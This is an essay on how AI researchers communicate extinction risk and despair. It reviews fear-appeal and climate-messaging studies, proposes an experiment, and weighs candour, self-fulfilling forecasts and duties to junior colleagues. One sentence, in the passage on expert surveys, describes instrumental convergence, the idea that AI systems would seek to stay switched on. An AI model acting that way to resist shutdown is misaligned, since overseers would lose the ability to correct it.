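*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who got the frightening message ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group.

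The effect was about twice as large when the message included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can take it.

| Kind of frightening message | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
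| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Stresses severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |

Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour. "Everyone dies" includes the listener, but it may feel less personal than a leaflet telling a woman that she too is at risk of breast cancer. Nate Soares's remark about his pension probably makes the danger feel more personal.

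In 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), though the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24. If the same holds for AI, a speaker gains little by making an already alarming message more alarming.

Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This finding may not apply to fatalistic messages, because leaving out an efficacy statement is different from telling people that nothing will work. The nearest evidence comes from experiments they reviewed that compared low with high efficacy. Wong and Cappella, with nearly 280 people in each comparison, found no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large one when it was high (0.81). Several smaller experiments found a similar gap, with low-efficacy effects at least slightly below zero. But Chu found that a low-efficacy message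 still worked (0.36), and the pattern may partly reflect other differences between the experiments.

The dispute over fear appeals also continues. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that such appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Much depends on whether researchers measure stated attitudes and intentions or actual behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart did not change how many people got vaccinated against tetanus.

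Most of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled were about health, and only 13 were about the environment or society. Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than health is, because it also requires government action.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One aimed to induce negative emotions. A control group read a passage of literature instead. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share information about it on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of a dull number-searching task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

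Inducing negative emotions increased sharing of the message by 12.1% compared with the control condition, more than any other method. But it also appeared to reduce the number of trees people worked to plant, which none of the 11 methods increased.

Gloom may not have caused the drop in planting. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation also reduced planting, although it raised support for climate policy more than any other method. The methods that reduced planting took the longest, and participants may have lost patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, and five other methods increased planting.

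Giving people something to do isn't enough either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people their carbon footprint, a method that large environmental agencies promote, did not change their behaviour.

Belief in climate change among participants in the 63 countries averaged about 86 out of 100, and the methods worked mainly on people who weren't sceptics. Someone warning about AI faces far more listeners who doubt that the danger is real.

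### Climate scientists who felt hopeless

Climate scientists have also expressed despair publicly, and in larger numbers than AI researchers. In 2024 Damian Carrington of the Guardian surveyed senior authors of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. According to Common Dreams, 383 of the 843 he contacted replied. Of these, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming by 2100. The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024) reports that only 6% thought the world would meet the agreed 1.5°C limit.

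"Sometimes it is almost impossible not to feel hopeless and broken," Ruth Cerezo-Mota told Carrington, whose Guardian article *'Hopeless and broken'* took its title from her words. He wrote that many other scientists had used words like "infuriated", "scared" and "overwhelmed". The article described the scientists as determined to keep fighting, so their despair, like Yudkowsky's in 2022, did not amount to resignation. More than half of those he contacted did not answer, and distressed scientists may have been more willing to reply.

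Some social scientists who study the climate objected to the coverage. The Conversation's *Here's how climate social scientists are finding their way* agreed that climatologists "are not OK" but called such articles problematic. Carrington's survey recorded how the scientists felt, so it can't show how readers reacted. Readers might trust a despairing scientist more because the distress looks sincere, or less because a distressed person may judge evidence badly.

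If expressing despair damages a scientist's credibility, the fear-appeal experiments don't show whether the resulting loss of persuasiveness would be large or negligible. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected the source of a message to matter but had too little information to test this. In one experiment in their collection, Fukada found that a frightening message without an efficacy statement had an effect of 0.58 when it came from a credible source and −0.19 when it came from a less credible one. Only 76 women took part in each comparison, and a later experiment by de Hoog and colleagues found no advantage for the credible source.

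### Experiments on warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not style.

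Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result did not replicate in the third and largest experiment. All groups thought present harms were more likely than extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these findings are about individuals and that talk of extinction could still influence what governments regulate or funders support.

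Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and whether they would sign a petition, but the results in the main text of their article concern beliefs about AI. Johanna's forum post *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an Oxford master's dissertation that went further into policy. The experiment assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on catastrophic risk from AI. One article described only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

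The frightening article raised people's estimate of the danger the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which weakened its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, apparently because it persuaded readers that regulation could work, but the differences between the three were too small to be sure of. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. People who felt fear while reading were more likely to support a pause, and people who felt hope were less likely to.

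These results agree with the theory that efficacy matters, but they complicate it for groups such as MIRI, which want a halt and not just regulation, because hope may persuade readers that existing efforts are enough. The evidence is limited. Each emotion had only one article, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna admits testing too many things and asks readers to interpret the results with caution.

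*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings on different topics, rather than in different tones, in message tests with 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy and communications, recommend campaigning on everyday harms. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may attract attention but then lose the audience. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions based on the same theory and found no support for them, and in their samples messages that mentioned death were not reliably weaker.

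They also suggest, more persuasively, that people already in AI safety are unusual because a warning of death moved them to act. If so, these people are poor judges of how the same warning will affect everyone else.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups of conservatives and liberals who recorded their reactions to messages as they listened in July and August 2026. The sequence that worked best with both began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then raised future catastrophe. The findings are the consultancy's own account, and the tests had no comparison group.

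*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event in March about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and a longer discussion that included objections followed. Afterwards, the 89 people who had answered both surveys gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

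### Testing an expert's despair

None of these studies gave two groups the same forecast from the same expert and varied only whether the expert had lost hope. Johanna came closest, but the hopeful article also contained information that the frightening one lacked. Perhaps nobody has run such an experiment. Without one, there is no good evidence on whether AI researchers persuade more or fewer people by voicing despair than by giving the same forecast calmly.

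Researchers could film an expert who puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 50%. She would explain this calmly in one version. In a frightened version, she would say that she lies awake at night but thinks people can still prevent it. In a despairing version, she would say that she no longer expects anything to work and has stopped saving for old age. Her argument and estimate would be the same in all three. Half the viewers of each version would also hear a remedy, such as an international halt, and how to ask their representative to support it. Even the despairing expert could name a remedy, as Yudkowsky did in *TIME*, while doubting that anyone will adopt it. A seventh group would watch a video about AI that didn't mention the danger. Several actors should play the expert, so that the results don't depend on one person's manner.

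Afterwards viewers would give their own risk estimate and say how worried they were, how much they trusted the expert, and whether they thought anything could prevent the disaster. They should also guess what the expert privately believes, because some may take her despair as a sign that the real figure is worse than the one she gave. The videos would then differ in their apparent forecast as well as in mood.

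The climate messages affected sharing and tree planting very differently, so the researchers would also need to measure an action that requires some sacrifice. They could let viewers donate part of their fee to a group working on AI policy. Donating takes almost no time, so this would avoid the problem that Vlasceanu and colleagues had.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

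n = 15.7 / d².

If despair had as large an effect as including an efficacy statement seems to have, a difference of 0.22, about 325 people in each group would be enough to detect it. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would require about 1,570 people in each group, or 11,000 in all, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined.

The researchers should contact all participants again after a week and after three months to ask about worry, sleep and hopelessness, and whether they have done anything about AI. They could also ask younger participants whether they have considered working on AI safety. The people most upset by the despairing video might be the least willing to answer, so the researchers would have to compare the groups' dropout rates.

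They would also have to protect participants by excluding anyone at risk of suicide, offering support, and explaining that experts disagree about the danger. Explaining this immediately might erase the effect they hoped to measure three months later, but leaving people frightened for that long would be hard to justify. One compromise is to give every group the same explanation straight away and measure any effect that remains. Even then, one video is a weak substitute for hearing senior colleagues talk this way for years, and nobody could ethically assign young researchers to that.

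## What prominent researchers owe their audiences

Researchers have to choose how to speak about the danger before there is a decisive experiment. Some writers want them to say in public whatever they say in private, while others want them to consider first how listeners will respond.

### The case for saying it in public

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi as a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example is about permission, but it also supports candour, because nobody can sensibly give or refuse permission without knowing the odds. If the people building AI think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the public is entitled to hear that figure and the reasons for it.

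Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks forecasts of extinction are mostly guesswork, but she accepts part of this argument. She told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and compared them with the public during the 2008 banking crisis.

It is less clear that audiences are entitled to know how a researcher feels. Usually the researcher's estimate of the risk would be enough. But a researcher who puts the risk at 1% and then quits has told the public something beyond the figure. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit, as saying that senior people "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". If he is right, the public hears a milder assessment than colleagues do.

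Nate Soares argues that this kind of softening also causes mistrust. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction. After the bill was vetoed, one drafter concluded that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to protect big companies from competition, since people who really feared extinction would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

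The events of September 2026 support him only in part. Axios reported that a panic broke out online when millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. But the researchers hadn't hidden it. Hinton had given his estimate on television, and several company heads had signed a public statement in 2023. Many people who heard the estimates still didn't believe the speakers were sincere. The blogger Sean Goedecke describes outsiders who thought true believers would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. A columnist for TechCentral.ie accepted that Coxon was sincere, but suspected the companies of wanting regulation that would keep out new competitors. Plain speaking by AI company employees can't remove that suspicion. The public's right to know is therefore a better argument for candour than the promise of greater trust.

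Candour doesn't require showing anguish. Soares says the courage he recommends is about the content of a statement, not its tone, and that a speaker can politely tell a senator what they believe and add that the senator needn't agree. Gretta Duleba, writing for MIRI, argues that politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand the danger, which is also a point about content. Candour and concern for listeners conflict mainly when a researcher believes that nothing will work.

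### How a forecast can make itself true

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet have argued that predictions of doom lead people to think catastrophe is inevitable. "Pessimists just get depressed and give up," LeCun wrote, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair*. The article quotes members of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt in AI development, describing months of grief and trouble sleeping and eating. These people were distressed, but they had joined a campaign, so they are poor examples of people giving up.

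LeCun's fear is still reasonable. Suppose a project needs 40 contributors and 50 people are willing, so it will succeed. Then somebody they all respect announces that it is doomed, and 20 of them leave. With only 30 left, the project fails. The forecast was false when the speaker made it, but it caused the failure that now seems to confirm it. Nobody lied, yet the failure makes the speaker look wise, and the 20 who left can cite it as proof that they were right to go.

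The announcement matters only because the project was near the threshold. If 70 people had been willing, losing 20 would still have left enough, and if only 35 had been willing, the project would already have been failing.

In practice nobody knows the threshold. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60. Then n contributors succeed with probability

(n − 20) / 40,

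which is 75% for 50 contributors and 25% for 30. If the respected researcher announces a 75% chance, the 50 stay and she is right. If she announces 25%, 20 leave and she is right again. Honesty can't tell her which figure to give, because either one becomes accurate once she has said it. But she can say that the chance is 75% if 50 people stay and 25% if only 30 do. This is true whatever her listeners decide, and it tells them why their decision matters.

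### William James and the train robbers

The philosopher William James wrote about beliefs that help make themselves true. In *The Will to Believe*, he explains why a few robbers can loot a train full of individually brave passengers. The robbers can count on one another, but each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If the passengers believed that the whole carriage would rise with them, each would rise, and nobody would try to rob a train. In his 1895 lecture *Is Life Worth Living?*, James describes a climber who can escape from a ledge only by a dangerous leap. If the climber trusts himself, he makes it across, but if he doubts, he hesitates until he is trembling, and falls.

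James was answering W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought it absurd to apply this rule where faith in a fact can help create the fact. But he allowed such faith only on questions that evidence can't settle and that are still open for the person concerned. He wrote that in dealing with nature, people are "recorders, not makers, of the truth".

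Applied to AI, this separates two questions that despair tends to blur. Whether a training method gives a system the goals its developers intended is a fact about nature that trust in the method won't improve. Misplaced confidence could even lead developers to skip tests, as a climber who trusts his rope may not check it. Whether enough people and governments will support a halt is much more like the question facing the train passengers.

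In 2022, Yudkowsky despaired of both technical and political solutions. By March 2023 he was proposing a political solution, though his technical forecast hadn't changed. Listeners who gave up on politics after hearing him on Bankless that February had relied on the part of his forecast that he soon revised.

James's argument doesn't oblige anyone to be hopeful, though. He conceded that nobody can believe Abraham Lincoln is a myth just by willing it, and a person who puts the probability of extinction at 99% may be just as unable to believe in survival. His argument also doesn't excuse false reassurance, because a passenger who resists train robbers on a stranger's baseless promise that everyone else will join in may be the only one shot.

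### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

An alarming forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose the same project needs 40 people and only 30 are working on it. Someone warns that it will fail, 15 worried people join, and it succeeds with 45. The person who gave the warning looks foolish, even though it had the right effect.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists disasters that people once expected technology to cause, including nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation, and remarks that the demand for them seems "much greater than the supply". A list like this mixes mistaken warnings with warnings that people acted on. A 1950s prediction that more and more fallout would collect in children's teeth might now appear on it, although alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 test ban. The article does say that each prediction should be judged on its own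 reasoning.

People who issue warnings can abuse this defence, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it. Readers can check whether anybody did what the warning recommended. The atomic scientists of 1946 who demanded "one world or none" can't take credit on these grounds for the absence of nuclear war, because no world government took control of the bomb.

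The same estimate may drive people away or bring them in, as the mixed reactions to the "Death with Dignity" post showed. Experiments on fear appeals suggest that frightening messages work better when they also tell people that something can be done. The objection that forecasts can be self-fulfilling therefore applies mainly to fatalistic messages, and much less to high risk estimates that come with a remedy.

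Véliz worries about a third reaction. She told The Irish Times that frightened people may hand over power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) gives the example of a technology executive who scares the public into trusting him to control the thing he is building. This is a good reason to be suspicious of speakers who propose giving themselves more power, but it applies poorly to Coxon, who objected to private companies making these decisions at all.

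A few frightened listeners may also turn to violence. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) discusses the man who threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. The suspect had told podcast reporters that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams argues that people who see an apocalypse coming tolerate more risk and are more willing to support extreme acts.

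Believing that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity can't be enough by itself to make someone violent. The Politico poll implies that tens of millions of Americans believe it, and hardly any have attacked anyone. Still, a speaker with a huge audience will reach some of the few who might, and can explain to them why violence is wrong and wouldn't help. Yudkowsky did so in 2022, partly by arguing that somebody who breaks moral rules in a hopeless situation gets nothing in return. That argument became less useful once he thought a political solution was possible, but a speaker with some hope for politics can make a better one, that an attack would discredit the political campaign.

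### What alignment researchers are qualified to predict

Forecasts of doom usually combine a claim about technology with a claim about politics. A researcher might think that superintelligence, if somebody builds it, has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe. Ignoring other dangers, that researcher's overall estimate will be 18% if they think there is a 20% chance that somebody builds it, and 81% if they think there is a 90% chance. The difference between worry and near despair here comes entirely from a guess about companies and governments, and years of work on neural networks do little to make that guess reliable.

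Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for their book, that they "don't claim to have expertise on effective politicking", but they say that people have to start talking about the threat at some point. This admission is consistent with the book's conditional title, but would be harder to reconcile with a prediction that governments won't act.

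Politicians can also change their positions quickly. Soares's 2025 post quotes Senator Ted Cruz arguing that regulation would leave the United States behind China in AI. In September 2026 Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". He may never vote for a halt, but anyone who had ruled out his support in 2025 would have been too confident.

Limited expertise in politics shouldn't keep researchers from discussing it altogether. Nobody has a good record of predicting treaties on new technologies, and someone who has worked at two AI companies, as Coxon had, knows more than most people about how they compete. He knew less about governments and was appropriately tentative about them.

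Some critics go further and doubt researchers' authority on AI itself. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Véliz makes a similar point with two forecasts. A group of nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a group of 89 experts and skilled forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. She infers that everyone is "clueless". The forecasts cover different events and periods, which explains some of the gap, but they are still far apart.

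"AI expert" is also a broad label. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to the case for expecting disaster. So a prominent machine-learning researcher may not know the argument, or may not have examined it closely, whether he calls the danger absurd or has become frightened of it.

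*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum post, advises judging the argument rather than the pedigree of whoever makes it, but few listeners have time for that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that at the Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 60% of those with little prior familiarity raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them, while no self-described expert raised theirs. A speaker who mainly persuades the people least able to check the claims has more reason to tell them which claims are guesses.

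### What mentors owe junior colleagues

Junior researchers depend on senior colleagues for jobs, references and a sense of which problems deserve years of work, so they can't ignore those colleagues' despair as easily as a newspaper reader can. AE Studio's survey also found that alignment researchers tend to overestimate one another's pessimism. A mentor's passing remark about not expecting to grow old can therefore do more harm than the same remark on a podcast.

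Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, tried to meet this responsibility with a post for young readers called *You will be OK*. He thought AI would most likely vastly improve most people's lives, and that many young readers were in a good position to do well if they looked after their health and didn't panic. On 1 January 2026 he added a note explaining that the title was a prediction and not a guarantee, and that he wouldn't trust anyone who guaranteed how AI would turn out.

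Some readers criticized *You will be OK*. One said the post ignored the concerns of the average young person, such as whether they would have a job. Another thought that AI laboratories strongly select for optimists, which made it more noteworthy that so many informed people there, including Barak, were deeply concerned. These criticisms are fair. Reassurance from a senior person can mislead as easily as gloom can, and Barak's title left out his caveats, just as some headlines left out Hinton's.

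A mentor who thinks a line of research can't work should say so, because a student could otherwise waste years on it. "Interpretability won't solve this" is a judgement within the mentor's expertise and helps the student choose something else, whereas "Nothing will solve this" is partly a guess about politics and doesn't help them choose.

Mentors should be even more careful with advice about life outside work. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* compares the mood around AI to the one that leads some young people to cite climate change when asked about having children, and argues that the mood around AI harms long-term planning and mental health. Soares may reasonably stop saving for retirement based on his own forecast, but a 22-year-old who does so because of Soares takes the same risk with less understanding of the reasons, and will have decades to regret it if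 the forecast is wrong.

### Whether these demands are unfair to the speaker

It can seem cruel to tell frightened people how to express their fear when nobody asks technology executives to hide their enthusiasm in case it makes people careless. The TechCentral.ie columnist also writes that it isn't Coxon's fault if some people leap from a risky technology to an automated apocalypse.

This objection defeats any duty to seem hopeful. Researchers can't directly control their feelings, and faking optimism deceives the public, which the argument for candour rules out. Making researchers keep their fear to themselves would also recreate the situation Coxon complained about. Yudkowsky's own rule about breaking down only in private comes close to requiring that silence.

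Asking speakers to be clear demands less of them than asking them to be cheerful. A doctor may cry while giving a patient a bad prognosis, and the patient may be grateful for it, but the patient still needs to know what the prognosis is and what treatments remain. Prominent researchers are in a similar position when they choose to address the public, and after 2023 none of them can be very surprised when a headline sensationalizes a sad remark. A researcher caught by a reporter on a bad day deserves more leniency than one on a planned media tour.

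### Practices that survive the objections

A researcher can meet most of these objections without hiding either a forecast or a feeling:

- Give the estimate and the feeling separately. "I put it at 20%, and it frightens me" prevents listeners from inferring one from the other.
- State the conditions. Krueger (2026) wrote that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in about five years "absent a course correction", and that extinction was not guaranteed but could be more likely than not. He then named an international ban on developing more powerful systems as the main action to take.
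- Say which parts of the forecast come from technical knowledge and which are guesses about companies or governments.
- Say what you are still doing and what the listener could do. A layperson commenting on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* said that people lose interest once they think they can't influence anything. A PauseAI volunteer replied that, despite being bad at organising, they had started a local group and had some effect on their federal representative's office.
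- Correct misreports prominently. The Irish Times, which moved Hubinger's 10% forward to 2030, also attributed it to a "whistleblower", and Véliz had used the same figure and date in her post six days earlier.
- Say in advance what would change your mind.

Véliz would reject much of this because she doesn't think the public should give such forecasts so much attention. She says predictions are guesses at best and often "power plays in disguise", and she would rather ask people what future they want and what would bring it about. A conditional warning comes fairly close to that, since it describes what leads to what and leaves the choice open. Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, and would object that even a careful forecast keeps that story in circulation. Abrams wants less apocalyptic language, and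 adding conditions to a prediction of extinction wouldn't make it much less apocalyptic.

Soares thinks that a researcher who answers a politician's question by weighing a 25% risk against a 90% one communicates only "wishy-washy uncertainty", and should first say that the whole enterprise is reckless. In his view, even somebody who expects humanity to change course should say plainly that the present course leads to disaster. He would presumably dislike any list of hopeful activities that obscured that message. A commenter disagreed with him about the simple demand to stop, arguing that somebody who puts the risk at 25% can think that many ways of stopping would make matters worse, and so can't honestly call for a stop without saying which kind. The commenter compared this with Iranian leftists who argued confidently that the Shah's regime should end, without knowing what would replace it.

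Both of them could accept a statement that gives the danger first and then the conditions. The order matters because most listeners will remember only the beginning, and some reporters will quote nothing else.

Saying what would change one's mind is the hardest practice to get right. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum user called Valentine proposed that people worried about doom plan to pause and reconsider in 2028. People with long forecasts could reasonably refuse. For example, if the risk in Soares's ten-year estimate from October 2026 were exactly 50% and spread evenly, there would be about an 86% chance of everyone still being here at the end of 2028, so surviving until then would be only weak evidence against his estimate. He would do better to name events, such as an alignment method passing a test he specified beforehand, or major governments signing and keeping a treaty.
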